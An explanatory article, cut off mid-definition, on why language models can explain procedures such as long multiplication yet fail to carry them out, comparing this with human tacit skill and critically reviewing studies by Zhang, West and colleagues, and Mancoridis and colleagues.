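# Language models that explain procedures correctly but fail to execute them, and the comparison with human skill

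## What it means to explain a procedure and to execute it

A large language model is a computer program that continues text piece by piece, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Such programs can usually describe long multiplication correctly, but some get the product wrong when given two numbers to multiply. People often show the reverse, as when a good typist or cyclist explains the skill poorly. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how to interpret the models' failures. Some think the models lack the skill, others blame a shortage of working space, and others point out that people also fail to carry out procedures they can explain.

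*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The prompt told the model to compute 62 × 79 by standard long multiplication and set out the format, with a finished example (39 × 44 = 1716). Qwen3-8B correctly wrote the two partial products, 9 × 62 = 558 and 70 × 62 = 4340, but then added them to get 4858 instead of 4898.

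The error is odd because adding 558 and 4340 requires no carrying, and the only wrong digit is in the tens column, where the model had to add 5 and 4. It had just computed 9 × 62 correctly, which is harder. The problem was also within its usual range, since Qwen3-8B correctly answered 76.3% of a test set of two-digit multiplications (the larger Qwen3-14B answered 80.5%). Hong and colleagues trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, and its output also indicates that the model used the two products it had written but made a mistake when adding them.

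A *procedure* is a fixed series of steps, such as long multiplication, that gives the right result for every valid input. *Explaining* a procedure means stating its steps correctly in general terms. *Executing* it means carrying out the steps on a particular input and reaching the right result without outside tools. This definition excludes tools because many current systems have them. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the "harness", code that wraps around a model and, among other jobs, calls external programs for it. A harness that passes 62 × 79 to a calculator will return 4898 every time, but the result is evidence of the calculator's ability to multiply rather than the model's.

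A system shows an *explain-execute gap* when it explains a procedure correctly but executes it wrongly. Qwen3-8B clearly failed to execute long multiplication, but it is less clear whether it explained the procedure. The prompt had supplied the steps, and the labels the model wrote beside its partial products follow a pattern it could copy from the worked example, although it had to fill in the right numbers. Hong and colleagues were studying whether a model's written steps match its internal ones, so they had no reason to ask the model to describe long multiplication in its own words. A strict test of the gap must have the same system both explain the procedure and execute it.

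### Four combinations and a measure

An explanation can be right or wrong, and so can an execution, which gives four combinations. Each letter is the number of trials in its cell.

| | Execution right | Execution wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation right | States the steps and gets the result (*a*) | States the steps and misses the result (*b*) |
| Explanation wrong or missing | Gets the result and cannot say how (*c*) | Can do neither (*d*) |

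The expert in the textbook examples, who performs well and explains badly, belongs in cell *c*. Qwen3-8B on 62 × 79 belongs in cell *b*, if one credits it with the explanation. These cells are diagonally opposite, and the phrase *reversed gap* describes the explain-execute gap as the opposite of the expert's case. Many human experts belong in cell *a*, such as an arithmetic teacher who can both do long multiplication and explain it.

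The simplest measure of the gap is the probability of wrong execution given a correct explanation:

gap = P(execution wrong | explanation right) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

Suppose a researcher runs 100 trials and finds *a* = 60, *b* = 20, *c* = 15 and *d* = 5. The model explained the procedure correctly in 80 trials and failed to execute it in 20 of those, so the gap is 25%. The probability of a wrong explanation given right execution, *c* / (*a* + *c*), measures the human expert's pattern. Here it is 15 out of 75, or 20%. One system can therefore show both patterns on different trials.

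Comparing average scores for explanation and execution can hide how often a model succeeds at one and fails at the other. The comparison is easy to make because many benchmarks report the two scores separately. In the invented example, the model explains correctly 80% of the time and executes correctly 75% of the time, a difference of five points, but it does only one of them correctly in 35 trials out of 100. The difference between the averages equals *b* minus *c*, so failures in one direction cancel failures in the other, and the averages can be equal even when both kinds of failure are frequent.

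If the steps in the prompt count as a correct explanation on every trial, the gap between explanation and execution equals the error rate. With the same instructions, that was 23.7% for Qwen3-8B, 37.1% for Google's Gemma2-9B and 65.3% for Meta's Llama3.1-8B. These estimates of the gap are rough because the assumption about explanation is generous, and they apply only to two-digit numbers. Longer numbers would widen the gap, as they would for a person working without paper, so its size means little unless one knows which inputs the researcher chose.

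Guessing also distorts the measure. A system with no skill would still get half of yes-or-no questions right, so its gap would be 50%, which is misleadingly low. The *potemkin rate*, a related measure for concepts, corrects for this. It is the share of questions about a concept that a model answers wrongly after defining the concept correctly, rescaled so that guessing gives a rate of 1 where guessing is possible.

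### Knowing that, knowing how and knowing more than one can tell

Philosophers distinguished declarative from procedural knowledge long before language models existed. *Declarative knowledge*, or knowing that, is knowledge a person can state. *Procedural knowledge*, or knowing how, is knowledge a person shows by doing something. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an article in the philosophy of technology, gives knowing that Albany is the capital of New York as an example of declarative knowledge, and knowing how to ride a bicycle or fix the plumbing as examples of procedural knowledge. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle did much to popularize the distinction. As Stanley and Krakauer (2013) recount in *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts*, Ryle argued in 1949 that skilled action is more than applying truths the agent has already considered, and that it manifests a different state,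 which he called knowledge how.

Knowing how to describe multiplication is declarative knowledge, even though multiplication is a procedure. People show procedural knowledge of it only by multiplying. In these terms, the explain-execute gap is declarative knowledge of a procedure without reliable procedural knowledge of it.

*Tacit knowledge* is procedural knowledge that its holder cannot put into words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the best-known statement of the idea in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." He gave the example of people who can pick out a familiar face from a crowd of thousands but usually cannot say which features they recognised it by. He also worked out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright, which is to steer, for a given angle of lean, along a curve whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Cyclists follow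 this rule without having heard of it, and memorising it would not keep a learner from falling off.

Stanley, a philosopher, and Krakauer, a neurologist, object that scientists rarely define declarative knowledge clearly and tend to treat it as whatever a person can articulate. On their view, a person may know a fact and use it to guide an action without being able to state it. This matters for cell *c*, because an expert who cannot explain a procedure may still have the knowledge that an explanation would express.

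### Typists, a sugar factory and amnesia

Gordon Logan's group at Vanderbilt University and colleagues at Kobe University found one of the clearest examples of the expert in cell *c* among typists. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), 100 students and local residents first took a short typing test. They averaged 72 words a minute, about six keystrokes a second, with 94% accuracy. They then had 80 seconds to write the letters in their places on a picture of a blank keyboard. On average, they placed about 15 of the 26 letters correctly.

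The time limit and the awkward format might explain part of this. In *What skilled typists don’t know about the QWERTY keyboard*, the paper behind the announcement, Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues (2013) therefore tried other ways of asking, including cued recall and recognition, and still found the typists' explicit knowledge incomplete and inaccurate. Asking for one key at a time raised accuracy to 79%, still well short of 94%. In an experiment in *Do you know where your fingers have been?*, skilled typists judged where keys lie relative to one another. Those who had to imagine the keyboard made larger errors and took longer than those who could look at it or touch it.

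Typists seem never to have memorised the positions of the keys, according to Vanderbilt University's report of a further experiment. In it, 24 skilled typists learned the Dvorak keyboard, which puts the keys in different places. When tested after becoming reasonably proficient, they could place only 17 letters. This is evidence against the usual theory of automatic learning, which predicts that typists first know the layout and then forget it as the skill becomes automatic. Whether typists memorise the layout may depend on how they learn. Logan recalled that when he was at school, a typing class began with memorising the keyboard.

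The typists are good evidence that people can do more than they can state. They are weaker evidence about explaining a procedure, because they had to state the locations of keys, which are facts used in typing, rather than explain how to type.

A second line of work tested people on a system they had to steer. The psychologists Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, had volunteers run simple simulations on a computer. In the most famous of these the volunteer manages a sugar factory, choosing the number of workers so as to keep output near a target. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule behind it:

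P(t) = 2 × W(t) − P(t − 1)

Here P is output in thousands of tons, W is the workforce in hundreds, and both run from 1 to 12. If the factory made 5,000 tons last time and the player hires 800 workers, it makes 2 × 8 − 5 = 11, or 11,000 tons. On about two-thirds of the turns, the program also randomly raises or lowers the result by 1,000 tons. The target is 9,000 tons. The rule is short but hard to guess from experience, because each result depends on the previous one. Without the random changes, if a player starts from 6,000 tons and keeps 900 workers on, output will alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons until the game ends.

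Berry and Broadbent followed the task with a written questionnaire about how the system behaves. Practice made people better at controlling the system without affecting their answers. Verbal instruction improved the answers but had no effect on control, so the instructed volunteers ended up nearer to cell *b*. Control did improve when volunteers had the instruction and also talked aloud while they worked, but talking aloud without instruction did not help.

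The early experiments also found that people who controlled the system better tended to answer the questions worse. Researchers took this as a sign of two antagonistic ways of learning. Buchner and colleagues, including Berry herself, offered a simpler explanation. The factory has 12 output levels and 12 workforce levels, which makes 144 combinations, and the questionnaire samples from all of them. Good controllers stay near the target, so they see fewer of these combinations than poor controllers do. In the first experiment, 38 students each played two blocks of 30 turns. They hit the target range on only about 8 or 9 turns per block and answered about 5 of 12 questions correctly, where guessing would have yielded roughly 3. Across two experiments, as Buchner and colleagues had predicted, players with better control saw fewer combinations, and players who saw more combinations gave better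 answers, though only under certain conditions.

This criticism undermines the negative correlation but does less damage to the separate effects of practice and instruction, which do not rest on comparing good players with bad ones. Marescaux (1997), in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, went further and concluded from a review of related studies that players' knowledge of the sugar factory seems accessible to consciousness, with little support for a strong separation. Citing the sugar factory as proof that experts cannot explain themselves therefore relies on the 1984 interpretation, which is contested.

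The third body of evidence comes from patients. Henry Molaison, known for decades as H.M., lost the ability to form new memories of facts and events after a 1953 operation removed parts of both medial temporal lobes. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a shape while he could see his hand only in a mirror, which is hard at first because the movements look reversed. *The Nature of Amnesia* reports that his errors fell over three days, although he did not consciously remember having done the test. His language and perception were normal and his IQ was above average, so general cognitive decline cannot explain his memory loss.

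In *Intact acquisition and long-term retention of mirror-tracing skill in Alzheimer's disease* (1993), Gabrieli, Corkin and colleagues showed that other patients shared Molaison's pattern. Patients with Alzheimer's disease and patients with global amnesia remembered their mirror-tracing sessions poorly, yet learned and kept the skill as well as healthy people did and transferred it to a second pattern. Molaison still had the skill after a year. Neal Cohen and Larry Squire had already reported in 1980 that amnesic patients learned to read mirror-reversed words at about the normal rate while remembering little of the practice. They described this split using Ryle's terms, knowing how and knowing that.

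Psychologists call it a *dissociation* when one ability stays intact while another fails. A single dissociation does not prove that the two abilities are separate, because the one that survives may simply be easier. A *double dissociation*, in which each ability can fail without the other, is stronger evidence. Amnesic patients and patients with Parkinson's disease showed one on a task that involved predicting one of two outcomes from combinations of cues. The amnesic patients learned the task normally but remembered the training poorly, while the patients with Parkinson's disease remembered the training but failed to learn the task.

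Stanley and Krakauer dispute what the amnesia cases prove. They argue that Molaison knew what to do whenever he performed, because he received verbal instructions every time he sat down at the mirror. In their terms, practice improved his *motor acuity*, the precision of his movements, which is only one part of a skill. A more important limit for the comparison with language models is that these patients were unable to recall their practice, which differs from being unable to explain the task. Molaison had normal language and might have explained tolerably well how to trace a star in a mirror. The amnesia studies support separate systems for learning to do things and learning to recollect them. The typists are a closer match for cell *c* in the strict sense, which is good execution with a poor account of it.

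### How a language model writes an explanation and an answer

The comparison also needs a rough picture of the machine. A language model reads and writes *tokens*, units of text that may be whole words, pieces of words or groups of digits. Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so 4858 takes four tokens. To produce a token the program runs the network once over all the text so far. This run is a *forward pass*, and it yields a probability for every token the model could write next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. In symbols, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

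P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Most users let the program pick its output with some randomness, as Hong and colleagues did, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. It therefore makes sense to speak of a probability of wrong execution.

A model does a fixed amount of computation in each forward pass, however hard the next token is. If it has to give the product of two long numbers immediately, it must do all the work for the first digit in a single pass. It can avoid this limit by writing intermediate steps before its answer, because every later pass can read them. These steps are called a *chain of thought*. The partial products 558 and 4340 in the example above were steps of this kind. A *reasoning model* is one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, often with checks and second attempts. Qwen3-8B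 has a reasoning mode, but Hong and colleagues switched it off for their multiplication test. Their example therefore shows what the gap looks like in a small model with its reasoning mode off, but it is little evidence of how large the gap is in the strongest systems of 2026.

A language model produces both explanations and answers by continuing the text it is given, one token at a time. It does this whether the question is "How does long multiplication work?" or 62 × 79. It does not explain multiplication by looking up the steps it follows when it multiplies and reporting them. Its explanation and its answer may therefore disagree, since the network may use different internal computations to describe carrying fluently and to produce the digits of a sum.

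An explanation can also tolerate more error than an execution. There are thousands of correct ways to word an explanation of long multiplication, and a clumsy word does no harm. But each place in a sum has only one correct digit, so once Qwen3-8B chose 5 instead of 9, its answer was wrong regardless of what else it had written.

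## The view that models can state procedures without having the skill

Language models sometimes say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zheng Zhang (2025) takes this error as a sign that models can describe procedures without having the skill to carry them out. He argues that the problem comes from how the models are built and trained, so larger models and better prompts will not remove it.

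In his opening example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9 because 90 hundredths is more than 11 hundredths, which supports the opposite answer. It also gave 9.11 − 9.9 as 0.21 instead of −0.79. OpenAI's GPT-4o also chose 9.11 and mentioned software versions, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. Yet both models correctly explained that to compare decimals, you line up the decimal points and compare the digits from left to right. Claude Sonnet 4 even used these two numbers as a worked example and concluded that 9.90 is greater than 9.11.

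In the worked example, the model compared the two numbers correctly inside an explanation but incorrectly when a user asked for the comparison directly. This complicates Zhang's reading, because the model may have had the skill and failed to use it. On Zhang's theory, it was only reproducing a familiar kind of textbook passage.

Zhang calls the pattern "computational split-brain syndrome", after patients whose brain systems fail to coordinate. He also says language models have "comprehension without competence", the reverse of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed in nature. Competence usually comes first there, and simple organisms behave in complex ways long before they understand anything explicitly. The parallel is loose, because Dennett's point, as Zhang reports it, is about which ability comes first, and Zhang did not track when models learn to explain and to execute during training.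 Zhang also uses a lenient standard for comprehension, which a model meets if an observer who read its explanation would reasonably think it understood the procedure. Researchers who speak of "potemkin understanding" would deny that such a model understands at all.

In support of the theory, Zhang argues that models represent numbers badly internally, that they could not compute exactly even with good representations, and that knowing the right steps cannot make up for either fault.

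### Number tokens with mixed associations

An *embedding* is the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the network. Each token has one embedding, and training adjusts it to help predict the next token in every context where the token occurs. In simplified form, the embedding that training seeks for a token w is

e*(w) = the e that minimises Σ (prediction error in context c when w has embedding e)

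where the sum runs over all contexts c that contain w. The string 9.11 occurs in articles about the attacks of September 11, in lists of software versions and in arithmetic, so Zhang expects its embedding to be a compromise between these uses. A mathematician who writes "let a = 9.9, a real number" drops all the other associations. Zhang thinks models do this unreliably.

He tested the idea on LLaMA2-7B-chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023. It continued "9.11 is a" with words such as "day", "remembrance" and "tragedy", and "9.9 is a" with words such as "number" and "decimal". He also measured distances between the embeddings of numbers and found them irregular, with 10 closer to 1 (a distance of 0.20) than to 9 (0.55). He writes that 6 is also closer to 10 than to 7, but the distances he gives, 0.59 to 10 and 0.40 to 7, show the opposite.

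A bigger difficulty is that LLaMA2 has no token for 9.11. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) state in *Llama 2* that they split all numbers into individual digits. *LLM-as-Jev* (2026) confirms this and reports the same for Qwen, another family in which Zhang saw irregular distances. LLaMA2's input for 9.11 is therefore a 9, a point and two 1s, so no single embedding can average the meanings of the whole string. The link to September 11 must form later, as the network combines the digits. Digit splitting could also be a simple explanation for why 10 lies close to 1, since 10 is split into a 1 and a 0.

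The completions show that LLaMA2 associates 9.11 with a date, which could interfere with comparing it to other numbers. But Zhang found the association in LLaMA2 and the wrong comparisons in Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. To show that the association causes the errors, someone would have to suppress it in a model and check whether the same model's comparisons improve.

Bad representations of numbers can hurt arithmetic. *Goat* (2023) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues on models that split numbers inconsistently, so that 123 might become 12 and 3 while 234 becomes 2 and 34. These models barely learned to add two-digit numbers and scored zero on numbers with five or more digits. Designers can avoid this problem by splitting numbers more consistently, as Meta did.

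### Feed-forward layers that store patterns

Language models of this kind are *transformers*, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which gathers information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which transforms the result at each position. Zhang's example is 43 × 78 = 3354. Attention, he argues, can only take weighted averages of what is already in the text. It can represent the request to multiply 43 by 78, but it cannot produce 3354, so the feed-forward part must do so. He writes that part as

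FFN(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is the input and the W's and b's are numbers set in training. This function is piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the function is linear within each. Multiplication is different. If f(x, y) = xy, the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂x∂y is 1 everywhere, while for a linear function it is 0. A network of this form therefore cannot multiply exactly over all real numbers. It could approximate multiplication within a limited range, but Zhang argues that training pushes it to store a table of problems and answers instead. Such a table would fail on problems unlike those in training.

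Zhang's example does not fit the models he discusses. LLaMA2 splits 3354 into four tokens, so it only has to produce a 3 first, and 43 already contains a 3. *Tokenization counts* (2024) shows that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group digits in threes from the left, which splits 3354 into 335 and 4. Attention is also less limited than Zhang assumes, because it averages transformed copies of the embeddings rather than the embeddings themselves, and these copies can point in new directions.

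The proof about real numbers also has little bearing on long multiplication, which needs only the products of single digits. There are 100 pairs of single digits, and a piecewise linear function can match all 100 products exactly. Children memorize the same products as times tables. A person doing long multiplication recalls these stored products and combines them in the right order, so finding stored patterns in a model does not show that it cannot execute the procedure.

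Zhang acknowledges that his proof covers only networks that use max(0, ·), known as ReLU, and may not apply to others. LLaMA2 is one of the others. Touvron and colleagues used a function called SwiGLU, which multiplies one linear function of the input by a smoothed version of another. Write s(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). One unit of such a layer can compute a · s(a) · b, and another can compute (−a) · s(−a) · (−b). Their sum is

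ab · (s(a) + s(−a)) = ab

because s(a) and s(−a) always add up to 1. Two units are thus enough to multiply two real numbers exactly, if one ignores the rescaling of inputs between layers, as Zhang also does. Training may never find these weights, but the architecture of his main test model allows them.

Zhang's layer-by-layer test addresses the empirical question of what models learn in training. He gave LLaMA-2-7B prompts such as "23 × 96 =" and "63.7 + 3.5 =", ten for each operation, and measured how similar the network's internal state at each layer was to its final-layer state. Similarity rose from about 0.07 in the early layers to about 0.48 in the late ones, and the increase was almost the same for multiplication (0.404) as for addition (0.407). He interprets this as the network assembling an answer from stored patterns.

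A network that ran an algorithm over several layers could produce the same curve, because each layer adds to the result of the one before. The test also compares each layer with the last layer rather than with the correct answer, so it cannot show whether the arithmetic is correct. Zhang also cites Nikankin and colleagues, who found that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Their evidence is more direct because they analyzed individual neurons.

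### Multiplication and the circuit class TC⁰

Zhang also argues from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. He cites a proof by Li and colleagues that, in a single forward pass, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in a class called TC⁰. He claims that multiplication is outside TC⁰ because carries must pass from column to column in sequence. If so, no choice of weights could make such a transformer multiply exactly in one pass.

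The statement about multiplication is wrong, because multiplying two integers is in TC⁰, as *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) notes. TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of bounded depth whose size is at most polynomial in the input length. The circuits may use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates, which output "true" when more than half of their inputs are true. Multiplying a whole list of integers is also in TC⁰, by an algorithm of Hesse, Allender and Barrington that *Iterated multiplication in VTC⁰* (Jeřábek, 2020) later formalised in a weak theory of arithmetic.

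People work out the carries in an addition from right to left, but a circuit can find them all in parallel. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column between them adds up to at least 9, and the circuit can check this for each column separately. Multiplication amounts to adding many shifted rows, which a circuit can also do in a few layers. *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (2020) gives two-layer circuits for adding many integers, using gates that fire when a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a set value.

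Membership in TC⁰ removes Zhang's obstacle but does not prove that a transformer can multiply, since a transformer might be unable to compute some functions in the class. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024) proves that, for any length n, some transformer with a fixed number of layers multiplies every pair of n-digit integers correctly. The width allowed in the proof grows as n², and the numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length. A particular model has a fixed width, so the theorem does not guarantee that it can multiply numbers of every length. The theorem also does not show whether ordinary training would produce such a network.

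Zhang's argument would work better for evaluating logical formulas, an example Chiang gives. One such formula is (0 ∧ ¬1) ∨ (¬0 ∧ 1), where 0 means false and 1 means true. A transformer can check in one pass whether a formula like this is well formed, but working out whether it is true is beyond TC⁰ if, as most theorists believe, TC⁰ is smaller than a class called NC¹. A model could therefore explain perfectly how to evaluate these formulas and still be unable to do it for all of them in one pass. This limit applies only to immediate answers, because Li and colleagues also proved, as Zhang reports, that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer solve problems outside TC⁰.

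### Descriptions that do not guide execution

Zhang's remaining claim, the most relevant to the explain-execute gap, is that models learn to continue instructions and to continue sums as two separate habits. Training texts often put instructions next to calculations, as in "To multiply 23 × 17, first multiply 23 × 7 = 161". A student who reads this is supposed to connect the instruction with the operation, but a model in training only has to predict the next token. Zhang argues that nothing in this objective makes the model use the instruction when it calculates.

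To look for the separation, he wrote 250 arithmetic problems, 50 for each of five operations, in three forms: an instruction ("To multiply 56 and 76, first break one number into parts..."), an equation (56 × 76 = 4256), and a sentence about a worker who makes 56 parts a day for 76 days, 4256 in total. He ran all the texts through LLaMA2-7B-chat and compared their embeddings using a two-dimensional map that keeps similar points together and the distances between group averages. The instructions formed a separate group, while the equations and the sentences about workers lay closer to each other.

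Texts with different wording would form separate clusters anyway. Recipes and shopping lists probably do too, although a cook uses both to make the same dish. In Zhang's examples, the equation and the worker sentence both contain the answer 4256 and the instruction does not, which could be enough to explain why the first two cluster together. Because the answer was already in the text, LLaMA2 did not have to calculate anything. The experiment shows that the model represents instructions and completed sums differently, but it could still use the same computations to explain and to execute.

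Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, used a method that better separates wording from computation. They studied five open models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they paired 500 prompts with altered versions that had different answers, and identified the connections that most affected the answer. They then ran the model on one task with only another task's connections intact, replacing the activity elsewhere with activity from the altered prompt. If the model still favours the right answer, the two tasks use many of the same connections.

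The models used similar connections for 2 * 1 + 3 and for "two times one plus three". This counts against Zhang's expectation that poor number representations prevent arithmetic machinery from working across formats. However, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 90.8% with digits to 77.2% with words, and the smaller Qwen3-1.7B's fell from 82.2% to 45.4%.

Other results fit Zhang's view better. Calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression in words relied on largely different connections. In Llama-3.1-8B the connections for spelling out could also do a fair part of the calculation, which Kisako and colleagues attribute to surplus connections in their selection. They also asked the models which part of an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. Qwen3-8B answered correctly every time, but neither the connections behind these answers nor those for calculation could fully support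 the other task. The models may identify the first step correctly and then calculate some other way, perhaps working on several terms at once. That comes close to what Zhang predicts, although naming the first step is much less than explaining a procedure. Kisako and colleagues also examined only the first token of each answer in their main experiments, so the models had no chance to write out their work.

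### Multiplication with the steps supplied

Zhang's multiplication tests are better evidence about explaining and executing than his embeddings, because the same models did both. He asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to multiply numbers of equal length without outside tools, either directly or by following correct steps that he supplied. The table gives the share of correct final answers.

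| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 digits, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
| 5 digits, steps supplied | 5% | 95% | 100% |
| 10 digits, direct answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 digits, steps supplied | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In a separate condition, he asked the models to write the breakdown themselves. For ten-digit numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did this perfectly, while GPT-4o got 65% of the steps right. Claude and Gemini could therefore state exactly how to multiply ten-digit numbers, but they failed on all 20 of the problems they tried. This is a clear gap between explaining and executing, although the samples are small and newer models have since replaced all three.

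The five-digit results suggest that descriptions do guide execution, since adding the steps to the prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4 from 10.5% to 100% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0% to 95%. Zhang argues that the steps break the problem into pieces short enough for the model to complete from memory. That may be true, but the description still determined which pieces the model wrote and in what order. The direct condition is also a poor test of long multiplication, because the prompt prohibited breaking the problem down, which is how long multiplication works.

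The errors occurred when the models added up their intermediate results. On ten-digit numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash got 95–100% of the individual steps right, then failed to add the results in all 20 cases. GPT-4o failed at the same point in 19 of 20 five-digit problems. Qwen3-8B made the same kind of mistake when it added 558 and 4340. These models followed most of the description, so their failure was narrower than having no link between description and execution.

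Zhang thinks the problem extends beyond arithmetic. He cites Berglund and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time but reversed questions like "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?" only 33% of the time. But both figures measure recall of facts, not whether a model can execute a procedure it has stated.

### The prediction about reasoning models

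Zhang limits his analysis to models trained on next-token prediction, without tools or "explicit reasoning scaffolds", and his experiments cover only a few families, mainly LLaMA2, Claude and GPT-4. He predicts that the separation between instruction and execution will persist in reasoning models, but leaves testing this to future work. He regards the long chains of thought these models write as working around the fault without fixing it. Some researchers are less critical of the architecture. Song, who worked on a survey of reasoning failures, thinks scaling alone is unlikely to resolve all of them, according to Live Science.

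The prediction is open to some doubt because Zhang's argument relies on the training objective, and developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding answers that a checker confirms. This also rewards the written steps that lead to right answers, which encourages the model to connect steps with results in a way that next-token prediction does not.

The prediction could also come true without supporting the theory. Instructions and equations will probably form separate clusters in a reasoning model too, because they are different kinds of text. A fairer test would identify the connections a reasoning model uses to state the next step of a procedure, disable them, and see whether the model can still carry out that step. As of October 2026, no one seems to have published such a test. Kisako and colleagues have come closest, but their models had to answer immediately.

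## The view that models generate more than they understand

Zhang's account is about procedures, while *The Generative AI Paradox* (West, Lu and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader claim about anything a model can produce. Developers train models to reproduce what skilled people write or draw, so a model may learn to produce such work without understanding it. People almost always need a basic understanding before they can produce expert work. The paradox is that the same model can write better than most people and then make mistakes about its own text that few people would make.

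They put the hypothesis in symbols:

g(human, t) = g(model, t) ⟹ u(human, t) − u(model, t) > ε

Here t is a task, g is a score for generation, u is a score for understanding, and ε is a margin large enough to matter. The hypothesis predicts that if a person and a model write equally good summaries, the person will understand summaries clearly better than the model. A model can fit the hypothesis even if it scores higher on understanding than on generation. For example, a model that scores 80% on generation and 90% on understanding fits if people who score 80% on generation score 99% on understanding.

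West and colleagues suggest several causes but don't test them. Training rewards a model for reproducing text, and rewards understanding only where it helps with that, which is close to Zhang's complaint about next-token prediction. A model also imitates a medium with very many authors, so it may get the style of a document right and the details wrong. Finally, a model is trained on so much text (Wikipedia alone would take an average reader more than 32 years) that it can often reuse an existing solution where a person would have to work one out.

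### Choosing among outputs

The first test of understanding is whether a model that can produce a good answer can also pick one from a list. West and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 500 examples from each of 13 language datasets, covering dialogue, reading comprehension, summarisation, common sense and inference. Paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk judged the written answers and also took the multiple-choice version. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model beat people at writing answers but lost to them at choosing answers. Both models did so on 7.

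The human scores for writing and choosing measured different people. The workers judged reference answers that other people had written for the datasets, but they did the choosing themselves. The comparison therefore shows how well people in general write and choose, but doesn't show that a person who writes well also chooses well, which the hypothesis assumes.

GPT-4 did much worse when the wrong options were subtle. When choosing the correct summary of a news article, it was right every time if the wrong options came from other articles. For a harder version, the researchers created wrong options by swapping up to two names or similar details in the source text and having GPT-4 summarise the result. GPT-4's accuracy fell to 19%, while people stayed accurate. GPT-4 had written the wrong summaries and people had written the right ones, so part of this drop may have come from GPT-4 favouring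 its own style. The workers often preferred GPT-4's writing too, usually because it was longer, more elegant or more informative.

For pictures, the image generator Midjourney produced four images for each prompt and was counted as successful if one of them matched. CLIP and OpenCLIP models, as well as people, then chose the matching image from a pair. On prompts from a collection of everyday scenes, Midjourney succeeded 85% of the time, the best CLIP model chose correctly 87.5% of the time, and people 92.9%. On a harder collection, the figures were 62.6%, 84.5% and 100%. People clearly chose better than the models, but no single system both generated and chose images, and West and colleagues assumed, reasonably, that average people would draw worse than Midjourney.

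### Questions about a model's own output

In the second test, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote, for example, a news article to fit a given summary, and then had to pick the best summary of that article. West and colleagues used only articles that people had accepted as correct. Both models made frequent errors, and people who read the same articles did better. In the image version, people correctly answered about 96–98% of questions about Midjourney's images, while the best BLIP-2 model correctly answered 85–91% and Google's Bard 56–74%.

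Testing the hypothesis requires a different human baseline, in which people answer questions about texts they wrote themselves. West and colleagues assumed that people would be nearly perfect at this and did not test it. The assumption is plausible for simple questions, but the correct answer is debatable in some of their examples. GPT-4 wrote a story about Bob and two friends who build a house "after years of saving money and sketching designs". When asked how many times Bob sketched the house, it answered once, which they marked wrong because of the years of sketching. But in the story all three friends spend those years saving and sketching, and only one design is attributed to Bob by name.

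The gap often reversed when the writing had to meet exact conditions, with GPT-4 better at judging whether its text met them than at meeting them. In one such task, it had to write a ten-word sentence whose third word was "soft", seventh "beach" and tenth "math". West and colleagues think precise conditions are easy to check but leave a writer little freedom.

### Potemkin understanding

Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) come closer to the explain-execute gap in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, which tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They named the failure after Potemkin villages, facades built to look like real villages. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Asked to complete the third line of a poem whose first line ended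 in "out", it chose "soft". When asked, it recognised that the two words do not rhyme.

They argue that no human would give this combination of answers. Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function f: X → {0, 1} that marks each string as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set S ⊆ X for which

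if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

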